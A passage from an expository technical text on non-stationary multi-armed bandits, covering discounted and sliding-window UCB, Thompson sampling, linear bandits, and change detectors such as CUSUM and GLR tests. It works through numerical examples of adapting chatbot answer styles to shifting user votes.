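where N_i is the number of times style i appeared in the last τ rounds, and the average now covers only those appearances, all with equal weight.

The discounted bonus is twice as large because old votes always keep some weight in a discounted average. After a change, those votes cause an error on top of the usual random error, and Garivier and Moulines use half the bonus to cover each. A sliding window has no error from old votes once τ rounds have passed since the change.

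Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, point out that discounting needs less memory than a sliding window, because it keeps only a couple of running numbers for each option, while a window has to store every vote inside it. They also analyse a cruder method that erases everything at regular intervals. Its worst-case guarantees are equally good, but it has to relearn every option after each reset and accumulates losses while it does.

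### Noise and lag

The estimates jump around at random if the memory is too short, and describe users as they used to be if it is too long. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, call this a tension between remembering and forgetting.

For an approval rate p and a window that holds n votes on one style, the typical random error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 70%, the trade looks like this:

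| Votes in the window | Typical random error | New votes needed after a jump before they make up half the window |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 50 |
| 1,073 | 1.4 points | 537 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5,000 |

If the window holds only 100 votes for each style, a style that pleases 40% of users will look better than one that pleases 50% about 8% of the time. A window of 10,000 votes per style makes this mistake practically impossible, but if a style's approval rate jumps, half the votes in its window will still be from before the jump 5,000 votes later.

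The memory lengths of discounting and sliding windows can't be compared directly. A discounted average with memory 1/(1 − γ) has about the same random error as a plain average of twice as many votes, because it also gives small weights to many older votes. A discounted memory of 632 votes is therefore slightly less noisy than a window of 1,073.

### An example with four changes

Garivier and Moulines chose the memory length by minimising their upper bound on how often the algorithm shows a style that isn't the best. If T is the number of rounds and Υ the number of change points (moments at which the approval rates jump), their rules are

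$$\gamma = 1-\frac{1}{4B}\sqrt{\frac{\Upsilon}{T}},\qquad \tau = 2B\sqrt{\frac{T\log T}{\Upsilon}}$$

Suppose a developer expects 100,000 votes and four changes. Each vote is 0 or 1, so B is 1. The discount factor is 1 − 0.25 × √0.00004, or 0.9984. This gives a memory of about 632 votes and halves a vote's weight every 438 rounds. The sliding window is 1,073 votes long.

Now let approval of chatty answers drop from 70% to 30% after 20,000 votes on that style. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every round continues to show a chatty answer and that votes arrive at exactly their average rates. After n new votes the discounted average is 0.3 + 0.4γⁿ, and the window's average falls in a straight line:

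| New votes since the drop | Discounted average | Window average | Lifetime average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 64.1% | 66.3% | 69.8% |
| 250 | 56.9% | 60.7% | 69.5% |
| 500 | 48.1% | 51.4% | 69.0% |
| 750 | 42.2% | 42.0% | 68.6% |
| 1,000 | 38.2% | 32.7% | 68.1% |

The discounted average falls faster at first because it gives the newest votes the most weight. It reaches 50%, the approval rate of the detailed style, after 438 new votes, while the window's average takes 537 and the lifetime average would need 20,000. But the window finishes adjusting first. After 1,073 new votes, it contains nothing from before the drop, while the discounted average still gives old votes 18% of the weight and stands at 37%.

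To use these rules, the developer must guess the number of changes, but a rough guess will do because memory shrinks only with the square root of that number. If the developer expected one change instead of four, the discounted memory would double to 1,265 votes, and with sixteen changes it would halve to 316. The length of the project matters little if changes come at a steady pace. Garivier and Moulines give a version of the discount rule that uses only the number of changes per round, and it gives the same 0.9984 here.

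With these settings, the number of rounds spent on a style that isn't the best grows at most like √(ΥT) · log T for discounting and √(ΥT log T) for the window. Both are close to √T, the growth rate that no algorithm can beat when rates jump, but the constants are large. For a style that trails the leader by at least 20 points whenever it isn't the best, with ξ = 1, the window's bound allows about 71,000 wrong choices in 100,000 rounds. The bound for discounting exceeds a million, more than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. The theory describes how losses grow over time, but developers need simulations to estimate their size.

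Garivier and Moulines simulated three options over 10,000 rounds. One option paid off 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it paid off 90% of the time. The better of the other two paid off 50% of the time throughout. Ordinary UCB responded quickly to the rise because it had seldom tried that option and so gave it a large bonus, but it took a very long time to abandon the option after the fall. Discounting and sliding windows both adapted much faster, but the researchers had tuned them using the true number of changes, which a product team would not know.

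### The price of checking again

Forgetting costs something even when nothing changes, because the algorithm has to keep relearning what it already knew. Suppose the three styles keep their original approval rates of 70%, 50% and 40% for all 100,000 rounds. With ξ at 1, as in the earlier example, the rules settle into these patterns:

| Rule | Share of rounds on the best style | Thumbs-ups lost |
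|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UCB | 99.6% | 88 |
| Sliding window of 1,073 | 88% | 2,900 |
| Discount factor of 0.9984 | 66% | 8,100 |

Much of the gap between the last two rows comes from the doubled bonus. Setting ξ to 0.5, as Garivier and Moulines did in their simulations, reduces the losses to about 1,700 and 5,900. A team might reasonably set ξ even lower and accept a weaker guarantee.

The extra trials reduce losses after a change. In the earlier example, ordinary UCB used the chatty style in about 1,000 of the 1,100 rounds after the drop, while the window rule would use it in only about 250. By the time ordinary UCB had shown the detailed style as often as the chatty one, it had lost 1,350 thumbs-ups in all. Over the same 18,500 rounds, the window rule would lose roughly 600. It also tries the brief style about 440 times in every 10,000 rounds, compared with eleven for ordinary UCB, so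 it has a fair chance of detecting an improvement.

No algorithm can avoid this trade altogether. Garivier and Moulines' result that UCB must do badly when rates jump follows from a more general inequality:

$$(\text{regret in a stable world})\times(\text{regret with changes})\;\ge\; C\,T$$

where C depends on the approval rates. The proof considers an option that looks bad and that the algorithm tries N times in T rounds. Divide the rounds into equal blocks, and let this option become the best during one block chosen at random. If a block lasts about T/N rounds, it contains about one trial of the option, which is too little to reveal the change. The algorithm therefore misses most of the block and loses an amount proportional to T/N.

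Ignoring constants, any algorithm that loses only 12 thumbs-ups over 100,000 stable rounds risks losing about 8,700 when a change is possible. An algorithm that loses 316 in stable rounds can also limit its loss to 316 when a change is possible.

Random error in the votes is not the reason for this cost. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, studies a case without any noise, in which one of the neglected options may improve at an unknown time. A single trial would reveal the improvement, but the algorithm still has to make that trial. Let g be the size of the advantage the improved option would have, n the number of neglected options, and r the loss the algorithm may incur in a stable world. The smallest worst-case loss after an improvement is, up to constants,

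$$\min\left\{gT,\; g\sqrt{nT}+\frac{g^2nT}{r+gn}\right\}$$

Suppose there are two neglected styles, an advantage of 20 points and 100,000 rounds. Allowing a stable loss of 1 thumbs-up leaves a possible loss of about 5,800. Allowing 10 reduces it to 860, and allowing 100 reduces it to 170. A little checking therefore prevents much of the possible loss, but the benefit of more checking soon levels off.

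### Gradual drift and the variation budget

Counting change points makes little sense when tastes shift a little every day, since every round would then count as a change. Besbes and colleagues measure the total movement instead. They assume that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_i\,\big|\mu_{t+1}(i)-\mu_t(i)\big|\;\le\; V$$

where μ_t(i) is the approval rate of style i in round t and V is the variation budget. A sudden drop of 40 points uses up 0.4 of the budget, and so does a slide of 40 points over a year. Four such drops use 1.6.

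For K options, the best possible dynamic regret in the worst case is of order

$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

Besbes and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better, and that an algorithm that restarts at fixed intervals comes within a small factor of this limit. Their worst case again uses blocks. In each block, one randomly chosen option is better than the rest by an amount just too small to detect before the block ends. The budget limits how short the blocks can be, and the most damaging length is of order (T/V)^(2/3).

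The same power comes out of a simple calculation with noise and lag. Suppose one style appears in every round and its approval rate p moves by v per vote. A discounted average with memory m lags behind by about vm, and its squared random error is p(1 − p)/(2m). The sum of the squared lag and the squared random error is smallest at

$$m=\left(\frac{p(1-p)}{4v^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

If a variation of V = 1.6 is spread evenly over T = 100,000 votes, v is 0.000016. At 70% approval, the best memory length is then about 590 votes. Because v = V/T, this length also grows like (T/V)^(2/3).

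Wei and Srivastava used the theory to set both rules. Their discount factor is 1 − K^(−1/3)(T/V)^(−2/3), and their window has the matching length K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3). For three styles and the same budget, both give a memory of about 2,270 votes. This is larger than 590 partly because three styles share the votes, and partly because the rule fixes only how the memory should grow, not the best constant. In their analysis, the discounted version's regret has an extra factor of log T because old votes never disappear completely.

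In a product that runs for years, the budget grows with the number of rounds. The loss per round is then of order (Kv)^(1/3), which doesn't shrink however long the algorithm runs. Halving the loss would require the drift to slow to an eighth of its speed.

Zhang's more detailed formula shows how much of the loss comes from noisy votes. With Q as a limit on the total variance of the votes, the best achievable regret is, within a logarithmic factor,

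$$\min\left\{T,\;K+\sqrt{KQ}+(KQVT)^{1/3}+\sqrt{KT}\,\min(V,\sqrt V)\right\}$$

A thumbs-up vote has a variance of at most 1/4, so Q is at most 25,000 here. The two terms that depend on Q then come to about 270 and 2,290. The last term, the loss from checking for improvements, is about 690. Noise accounts for most of the loss from clicks, but the rest would remain even if voters were perfectly consistent.

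Nobody knows V in advance, so *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018), which introduced a sliding-window rule for linear rewards, adds a second bandit algorithm that chooses the window length by trial and error. In simulations with an unknown and growing budget, the paper reports much lower regret for this combination than for the window rule alone.

The budget is also a poor guide when all options move together. If users become harder to please and every style loses 20 points, the shift uses 0.2 of the budget even though the best style stays the best. Chen and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the 2024 Arena votes. An algorithm tuned to that drift would discard votes that still rank the styles correctly.

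### Thompson sampling with a discount

To explore, Thompson sampling draws a random value from a probability distribution over each option's unknown approval rate, then shows the option with the highest draw. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017) adds a discount. The algorithm counts successes S and failures F for each option and draws from a Beta distribution with parameters S + α₀ and F + β₀, where α₀ and β₀ describe the starting belief. After each round, it multiplies all the counts by γ, then adds the new vote to the matching count.

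Suppose the brief style has 40 thumbs-ups and 60 thumbs-downs, with α₀ and β₀ both 1. The distribution centres on 40% with a spread of 5 points, so draws almost never exceed 60%. After 2,000 rounds without a trial and with γ at 0.9984, the counts have shrunk to 1.7 and 2.5. The centre has moved only slightly, to 43%, but the spread is now 18 points. One draw in five now exceeds 60%, so the algorithm will soon try the style again.

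An earlier method discounted only the counts of the option just shown. Raj and Kalyani point out that it can then miss an improvement in a neglected option while the current favourite stays the same. Their own method did well in simulations, but *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) notes that it was published without an upper bound on regret.

### Letting the reward depend on the prompt and the answer

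The rules so far learn nothing about one option from votes on another. Linear bandits share information by describing each prompt and answer with a list of d numbers, or features, such as length, warmth and whether the question concerns code. The expected reward is x · θ_t, where x holds the features and θ_t the weight that users currently give to each. Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, estimate the weights by discounted least squares:

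$$\hat\theta_t=\arg\min_\theta\;\sum_{s=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-s}\,(X_s-x_s\cdot\theta)^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

The λ term keeps the weights from growing too large when there are few votes. The algorithm, D-LinUCB, then adds a bonus to each answer's predicted reward and picks the answer with the highest total. The bonus is larger for combinations of features with little recent data.

This setup separates covariate shift from concept drift. The prompts and available answers may change freely, and only changes in θ_t count towards the variation budget. If people ask fewer coding questions but judge each kind of answer as before, the weights don't change and the old votes remain valid. This separation works only if the features capture what users care about. If they leave out accuracy, for example, a decline in accuracy will look like a change in users' taste.

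The memory should be longer when there are more features. Russac and colleagues set γ to 1 − (V/(dT))^(2/3), where V now measures how much the weights change. With ten features (d), a budget (V) of 1.6 and 100,000 votes (T), the memory is about 7,300 votes.

They tested the method in a simulation built from 30 days of advertising data from the company Criteo. They fitted 50 weights to real clicks, generated new rewards from those weights, and reversed the sign of 60% of the weights at round 4,000. Before the change, the ordinary linear rule did better because it used all the data. Afterwards, the discounted and windowed rules recovered much faster. An algorithm that restarts only when it detects a change did not reliably detect this one. The features came from real users, but the drift was simulated, so the test shows how the algorithms handle a large, sudden reversal and little about how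 often one occurs.

The theory behind D-LinUCB contains an error. Russac and colleagues claimed that, with high probability, the estimation error stays within a fixed limit at all times, but Wu (2026) proves this false in *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares*. Discounting limits the effective amount of data, so the estimate keeps fluctuating, and new noise eventually pushes it past any fixed limit. The claim holds for any single round chosen in advance. To cover all T rounds, Wu adds 2 log T under the square root in the limit. With ten features, 100,000 rounds, γ at 0.9984 and common values for the other settings, this raises the noise part of the limit by about 25%.

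Wu lists seven later papers with the same gap, but notes that their algorithms may still work and that often only logarithmic factors in the bounds will change. Garivier and Moulines add up the probability of error round by round, so their results don't depend on the faulty step.

A linear model is also awkward for votes because it can predict an approval rate above 100%. Generalised linear bandits pass x · θ through a curve such as the logistic function, but they usually have to refit θ to stored votes. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) presents an update that needs the same computation and memory in every round, but its regret under gradual drift grows like T^(3/4) instead of T^(2/3).

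### Where chatbot feedback differs

All these methods assume a reward follows every choice, but few users vote. If 2% of answers get a vote, a window of 1,073 votes covers about 54,000 answers, and an improvement in a rarely shown style would take correspondingly longer to notice. Counting a missing vote as a zero reward would fill the window faster, but the algorithm would then favour answers that get users to click.

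Each vote should also arrive before the next choice, which doesn't happen when developers retrain in batches. If a team retrains after every 10,000 votes with a discount factor of 0.9984 per vote, the last 1,000 votes carry about four fifths of the weight, and most of the new data has little effect. Even without batches, discounting per vote ties the length of the memory to traffic. A memory of 632 votes lasts six days at 100 votes a day but an hour and a half at 10,000 a day, though users' tastes don't change a hundred times faster when traffic grows that much. Discounting per day or per month avoids this problem.

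A short memory is also more exposed to shocks that affect many votes at once. The bonus formulas assume that votes are independent, but the Arena votes were not. If all the votes in the window come from one week, a single shock can shift every one of them, and the formula will greatly understate the uncertainty.

A chatbot's list of options also changes. Each update changes what a "chatty" answer looks like, so the old votes under that label may concern a style that no longer exists. Features help only to the extent that they describe the new answers as accurately as the old ones.

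Some companies pay testers or offer credits to people who try a new version, which can make their votes more favorable. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) assumes this bias grows with the payment and combines incentives with both discounting and sliding windows. Regret still grew only like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, when the number of changes was fixed. The payments shrink with the gap between the estimated rewards, so the result wouldn't cover a flat payment to every tester.

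The standard analysis also assumes that the changes don't depend on what the algorithm shows. A chatbot that people use every day may change their tastes, in which case the best option depends partly on what the chatbot showed them before.

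## Detecting when preferences changed

Discounting and sliding windows forget old votes at the same rate whether or not users' preferences have changed. In the example with three answer styles, the sliding window lost 2,900 thumbs-ups over 100,000 rounds in which preferences stayed the same. An algorithm with a change detector can avoid most of that loss, because it keeps every vote as long as the votes look consistent. When they no longer do, it raises an alarm, discards the old votes and starts learning again. It is hard to detect a real change quickly without also raising many false alarms.

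### CUSUM and the detection delay

The classic detector is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which dates from the 1950s. Suppose 60% of users approve of a style, and the developer wants to know if approval falls to 55%. A thumbs-down is 0.45/0.40, or 1.125, times as likely at the new rate as at the old one. A thumbs-up is only 0.917 times as likely. CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these ratios, which are +0.118 and −0.087. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, write the sum after n votes as

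$$C_n=z_n+\max(0,\,C_{n-1}),\qquad C_0=0$$

where z_n is the logarithm for the latest vote. The detector raises an alarm when C_n crosses a threshold. As long as approval stays at 60%, the sum tends to fall, and the maximum in the formula keeps it near zero. Without that step, a long good period would push the sum far down and delay a later alarm.

Once approval has dropped to 55%, the sum rises by an average of 0.0051 per vote. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new rate p₁ and the old rate p₀:

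$$\mathrm{kl}(p_1,p_0)=p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p_1)\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

With a threshold of log(1/δ), the alarm comes when the recent votes are 1/δ times as likely at the new rate as at the old one. The detection delay is therefore about

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\mathrm{kl}(p_1,p_0)}$$

For δ = 0.01 the threshold is 4.6, which gives these delays:

| Change | Average evidence per observation | Observations needed |
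|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up share falls from 70% to 30% | 0.339 | 14 |
| Thumbs-up share falls from 60% to 50% | 0.0204 | 230 |
| Thumbs-up share falls from 60% to 55% | 0.0051 | 900 |
| Thumbs-up share falls from 60% to 59% | 0.00021 | 22,000 |
| Reaction falls from 0.1% of messages to 0.05% | 0.00015 | 30,000 |
| Reaction falls from 0.1% of messages to 0.09% | 0.0000052 | 890,000 |

Halving the size of a fall roughly quadruples the delay. If users vote on 2% of answers, collecting 900 votes takes 45,000 answers. The last row is for a reaction about as rare as the hearts on Meta's chatbot. The detector needs 890,000 messages there, but they contain only about 800 reactions, which is close to the number of votes it needed in the third row. A service with ten million messages a day would collect that many messages in about two hours, and one with 10,000 a day would take three months.

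These figures are the optimistic end of the range, because δ here isn't the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Every time the sum returns to zero, the detector gets a new chance to go wrong. With a threshold of 4.6 and a steady 60% approval rate, it would raise a false alarm roughly once in 20,000 votes. To keep the chance of any false alarm below δ over the whole run, Huang and Veeravalli describe a threshold that rises with the number of votes:

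$$\log\left(\zeta(r)\,\frac{n^r}{\delta}\right),\qquad \zeta(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{i^r},\quad r>1$$

If r = 2 and the rate falls from 60% to 55% after 10,000 votes, the threshold is about 24 when the alarm is raised, and the delay grows from 900 votes to about 4,700.

### Detectors that do not know the old rate

This version of CUSUM works only if both rates are known in advance. Three bandit algorithms deal with unknown rates in different ways, and each runs a separate detector for every option.

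CUSUM-UCB, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates the old rate from the first M votes on an option. From then on it keeps two running sums, one for falls and one for rises. If û is the early average, the sum for falls changes with each vote X as follows:

$$g \leftarrow \max(0,\; g+\hat u-X-\varepsilon)$$

The sum for rises reverses the signs of û and X. The setting ε makes the detector ignore small movements, and the detector raises an alarm when either sum reaches a threshold h. With û at 60% and ε at 2.5 points, the sum for falls is the CUSUM from the last example on a different scale, and h = 22.5 corresponds to that example's threshold of 4.6. But if M is only 100, the early average has a typical error of 4.9 points, about as large as the fall it should help detect. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues,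 2019) also identifies a mistake in the proof of CUSUM-UCB's guarantee. The proof applies an inequality for a fixed number of observations to a random number of them.

M-UCB compares recent votes with slightly older ones. Cao, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit*, take the last w votes on an option, split them into two halves, and raise an alarm when

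$$\left|\sum_{\text{second half}}X-\sum_{\text{first half}}X\right|>b,\qquad b=\sqrt{\tfrac{w}{2}\log(2KT^2)}$$

where K is the number of options and T the number of rounds. To choose w, the developer has to decide on the smallest change worth detecting. For three styles, 100,000 rounds and changes of at least 40 points, their formula gives a window of about 1,800 votes and a threshold of 149 thumbs-ups. For changes of 5 points it asks for a window of 115,000 votes, more than the whole project would collect.

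GLR-klUCB, the algorithm of Besson and colleagues, uses the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test. After n votes on an option, the test considers every way of cutting the sequence into an earlier and a later part. For each cut it measures how much better two separate approval rates fit the votes than a single rate does, and it keeps the best result:

$$\max_{s}\Big[s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:s},\hat\mu_{1:n})+(n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{s+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n})\Big]\;\ge\;\log\frac{n^{3/2}}{\delta}$$

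Here μ̂ with a range is the average of the votes in that range. The threshold on the right is the one Besson and colleagues recommend in practice. They proved a limit on false alarms for a higher threshold, but their simulations suggest that threshold is stricter than necessary.

| | CUSUM-UCB | M-UCB | GLR-klUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Accumulated deviation from an early average | Difference between two halves of a window | Advantage of two rates over one, at the best cut |
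| Threshold | h, a setting | b, from the window length | log(n^(3/2)/δ) |
| After an alarm | Restarts that option only | Restarts all options | Restarts all options or only that one |
| What the developer must know in advance | Size and number of changes | Size and number of changes | Number of rounds |

In the earlier example, approval of chatty answers fell from 70% to 30% after 9,743 votes, and the lifetime average took another 9,743 votes to fall to 50%. If the share of approving votes exactly matches these rates before and after the change, the GLR test with δ = 0.01 raises an alarm after 55 new votes, and M-UCB's test after about 370. M-UCB's stricter limit on false alarms accounts for part of the difference, but a GLR test with a similarly strict limit would still take only about 80 votes.

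Small changes are much harder to detect. After 10,000 votes at 60%, the GLR test needs about 6,000 new votes to detect a fall to 55%. If only 1,000 votes came before the fall, the statistic would level off at about 5 no matter how many votes followed, well below the threshold, which would be about 15 and rising. A detector needs enough votes from before a change as well as after it, so it can miss a second change that comes soon after the first.

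The GLR test takes a lot of computation because the number of possible cuts grows with every vote. Besson and colleagues found that testing only some of the cuts, and only at some times, had a negligible effect on regret.

### Showing styles that look inferior

If a chatbot has stopped giving brief answers, it receives no votes on them, so a detector that relies on votes can't detect that users have come to like brief answers. Such a detector therefore works only with some forced exploration, in which the chatbot occasionally gives answers it would otherwise avoid.

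Ordinary UCB tries every option occasionally, but not often enough to detect changes quickly. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, point out that good detectors need a number of votes proportional to log T, where T is the length of the run. The number of times UCB tries an inferior option in the whole run is also proportional to log T, so collecting enough votes could take a time proportional to T. CUSUM-UCB adds trials at random moments, while M-UCB and GLR-klUCB cycle through all the options at regular intervals.

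How often to do this is again a trade between two losses. If the algorithm spends a share α of its rounds on forced trials, those cost up to about αT in total. Each option then gets one forced trial every K/α rounds, so a detector that needs about log T votes takes (K/α) log T rounds. With N changes, the two losses together are of order

$$\alpha T+\frac{NK\log T}{\alpha}$$

which is smallest when α = √(NK log T / T). The developer doesn't know N, so GLR-klUCB replaces it with the number of restarts so far plus one, and explores more after each alarm.

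For three styles and 100,000 rounds, this schedule shows each style once every 161 rounds at first, and once every 72 after four alarms. If nothing changes and no false alarm occurs, the forced trials lose about 310 thumbs-ups, compared with 2,900 for the sliding window. But if the brief style improves and the detector needs 50 votes to register the change, forced trials alone would take about 8,000 rounds to collect them.

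Besson and colleagues used a tenth of this exploration rate in practice, and Huang and colleagues did best in their simulations with a twentieth. Huang and colleagues also tested a version without forced exploration. Over ten million rounds with about 126 changes, average regret was 20,700 with forced exploration and 22,300 without it, but they ran each version only twenty times, and the difference is smaller than its standard error. When the option in use changes as well, the detector can pick up the change from ordinary votes, so forced exploration matters most when only a neglected option improves.

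A chatbot has too many possible answers to test each one in turn. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses features of the answers to reduce the number of trials. If approval depends on ten features through a linear or logistic formula, testing ten suitably chosen answers is enough, because any change in the features' weights must alter approval of at least one of those answers. If the features leave out something users care about, the detector can miss a change in how much users value it.

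When approval also depends on the type of prompt, the method keeps a separate record for each combination of prompt type and answer. A change only in the mix of prompts, which is a form of covariate shift, then leaves the approval rate in each record unchanged and does not set off an alarm. But if coding questions make up 1% of traffic, they receive only 1% of the forced trials.

Developers have to arrange trials of brief answers deliberately, because random sampling from a trained policy may hardly ever produce one. They would have to request brief answers through the system prompt or keep an older model in service for a small share of users.

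### Guarantees and the spacing of changes

Each of these algorithms came with its own proof. Huang and colleagues replaced them with a single analysis that covers any suitable detector together with any suitable bandit algorithm. The bound on dynamic regret has five parts:

$$\underbrace{CTK(N{+}1)\delta_F}_{\text{false alarms}}+\underbrace{CTN\delta_D}_{\text{late alarms}}+\underbrace{(N{+}1)\,R\!\left(\tfrac{T}{N+1}\right)}_{\text{relearning}}+\underbrace{C\textstyle\sum_k d_k}_{\text{delays}}+\underbrace{C\,(\alpha T+(N{+}1)K)}_{\text{forced trials}}$$

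C is the largest gap in approval between two options. δ_F is the chance of a false alarm for one option between two changes, and δ_D is the chance that an alarm comes later than the allowed delay d_k. R(n) is the regret of the ordinary bandit algorithm over n stable rounds.

The first two parts contain T because the proof assumes that one false or late alarm can ruin every later round. With three styles, four changes, a 40-point gap and δ_F = 0.01, the first part alone is 6,000 lost thumbs-ups in 100,000 rounds. The analysis therefore makes both error probabilities smaller than 1/T. This brings the total to order √(KNT log T), while no algorithm can guarantee less than order √(KNT).

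The guarantee holds only if changes are far enough apart. Each stable period must give the algorithm time to detect the previous change and then collect data on the new rates. The required spacing grows like √(T log T), which is about 1,100 rounds here ignoring constants, but the constants are large. With the threshold used in Huang and Veeravalli's proof, detecting a 40-point change requires about 2,550 votes on a style before the change and up to as many after it. At one forced vote every 161 rounds, collecting 2,550 votes takes more than 400,000 rounds, four times the length of the project.

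In practice, detectors do much better than this. Huang and colleagues simulated five options over 100,000 rounds, with changes of 10 to 40 points at random times and a lower threshold than in the proof. With about ten changes per run, the best combination detected 88% of them. When the detectors missed a change, they typically missed about two in a row before detecting another, whereas the proof assumes that they never recover. The average detection delay was only about 25 rounds, but this excludes missed changes, which were probably harder to detect.

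False alarms were fairly common at that threshold. In runs with about ten changes, one version of the GLR test raised 8.5 alarms on average, and an average of 0.8 alarms per run matched no change. It still had the lowest regret of the methods compared.

### Methods that need no advance knowledge

GLR-klUCB doesn't need the number of changes as an input, but its guarantee still requires the changes to be well separated. Two other algorithms were intended to work without either requirement.

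AdSwitch, which Auer and colleagues published in 2019, gradually eliminates options that look inferior but keeps checking them for improvement. For each check, it picks a change size Δ at random and shows the option about 1/Δ² times in a row, which is enough to detect a change of that size. Its dynamic regret grows at nearly the best possible rate without any advance knowledge. But Besson and colleagues calculate that the number of operations grows like the fourth power of the number of rounds, so 100,000 rounds would take on the order of 10²⁰ operations. In their tests on short runs, GLR-klUCB did far better than a simplified version of AdSwitch.

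Wei and Luo proposed MASTER in 2021 to help almost any learning algorithm handle change. MASTER runs copies of the algorithm over stretches of different lengths, including short ones that start fresh at random times and try options the long-running copy has abandoned. Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. MASTER restarts if a copy earns much more than the lowest recent estimate, or if recent rewards fall far short of the estimates.

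Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, showed that these tests can't raise an alarm in any run of realistic length. The second test compares a shortfall that can't exceed 1 with a threshold that is at least 11.5 for a run of 100,000 rounds. An alarm is possible only in runs of at least 1.24 billion rounds, or 143 billion for a bandit with two options and the published settings. In shorter runs, MASTER amounts to restarting at random. *DARLING* (2026) also reports an error in the proof of MASTER's theoretical guarantee, with no known way to repair it. The proof uses the same probabilities for the random schedule before and after conditioning on other events.

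The simulations of Huang and colleagues show how much this matters. The figures are average dynamic regret over 100,000 rounds:

| Method | About 10 changes | About 316 changes | About 3,160 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB without a detector | 7,563 | 13,877 | 17,044 |
| CUSUM with klUCB | 4,455 | 14,294 | 23,309 |
| M-UCB's test with klUCB | 3,513 | 12,343 | 23,635 |
| GLR-klUCB | 976 | 6,225 | 13,334 |
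| GLR test with a separate klUCB | 972 | 6,191 | 13,247 |
| MASTER | 13,289 | 14,764 | 16,481 |

klUCB is a version of UCB with confidence limits suited to yes-or-no rewards. In the second-to-last row, klUCB does not learn from the forced trials, which simplifies the analysis and hardly affects the result. With ten changes, the GLR test reduces regret to about an eighth of UCB's, while MASTER does worse than UCB. With a change every 32 rounds or so, the changes come too fast for any detector to track, and two detectors do worse than using none.

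Detectors also do better in tests on real data, though none of these tests used votes on chatbot answers. Cao and colleagues used clicks on Yahoo! news stories and found that M-UCB had at least 50% less regret than the best earlier method. Gerogiannis and colleagues report consistent gains on nine data sets, including news clicks, advertising and clinical trials. They added the changes themselves in the data set built from Criteo's advertising data, as Russac and colleagues did in their earlier test.

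### False alarms across many segments

A product team will usually want to monitor many streams of votes at once, such as one for each combination of language, topic and subscription plan. Suppose there are 200 of these segments, and each segment's detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month. The team would get two false alarms a month on average, and the chance of at least one is about 87% if the segments are independent.

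The simplest fix is to divide the permitted error by the number of streams, as Gerogiannis and colleagues do when one trial updates several records. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 1%, even if the segments are correlated. In the delay formula, δ falls from 0.01 to 0.00005, and log(1/δ) rises from 4.6 to 9.9. Detecting a drop from 60% to 55% then takes about 1,900 votes per segment instead of 900.

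Splitting the votes by segment delays detection far more than the correction does. If each segment receives one vote in 200, the product has to collect about 385,000 votes before a typical segment has 1,900. A single detector on all votes would need only 900 to detect a five-point fall in every segment. But if only one segment changes, overall approval falls by 0.025 points, and the single detector would need about 35 million votes. It makes sense to run one detector on all votes for general changes and separate ones on the segments that matter most.

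Dividing δ doesn't help with shocks that affect many votes at once, because every formula in this section assumes independent votes. Suppose a fault on the site lowers approval from 60% to 58% for a week. A detector tuned to two-point falls raises an alarm after about 5,600 votes, which a busy product collects within days. The drop is real but temporary, and by the time approval recovers, a restart has discarded the votes that describe users' normal behaviour. Teams can reduce the damage by measuring how much approval normally varies from week to week and setting the threshold to allow for it, but detection then takes longer.

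When the detector raises an alarm, a team that trains reward models can keep the old votes, record the date, and check possible causes before deleting anything, because the alarm shows only that the approval rate changed.

### Slow drift

Detectors look for sudden changes, but verdicts on Chatbot Arena became harsher gradually, over many months. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested what happens when users' weights on the features shift by a random step every round. Their detector did better than a discounting method when the steps were small, even though they told the discounting method the true amount of drift. With yes-or-no rewards and the smallest steps they tried, discounting lost 3.4 times as much reward as the detector. Discounting did better only when single steps were very large, about a third of the maximum size of the weights.

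They suggest that a slow drift looks like no change over the period in which the algorithm is learning. The shift accumulates until it is large enough to detect, and the detector then restarts. This is a hypothesis about the experiments, since the theorem covers only jumps. If it is right, the date of an alarm can be misleading. When standards have been rising steadily for a year, the detector may produce an alarm in May even if nothing unusual happened in April.

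### Comparison labels and duelling bandits

The detectors above use absolute labels. For comparison labels, researchers study duelling bandits, in which the algorithm shows two options in each round and learns only which one the user prefers. Write P_t(a, b) for the chance that option a beats option b in round t. The yardstick is the Condorcet winner a*_t, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. If the algorithm shows a and b, its regret for that round is the winner's average margin over them:

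$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(P_t(a^*_t,a)-\tfrac12\big)+\big(P_t(a^*_t,b)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

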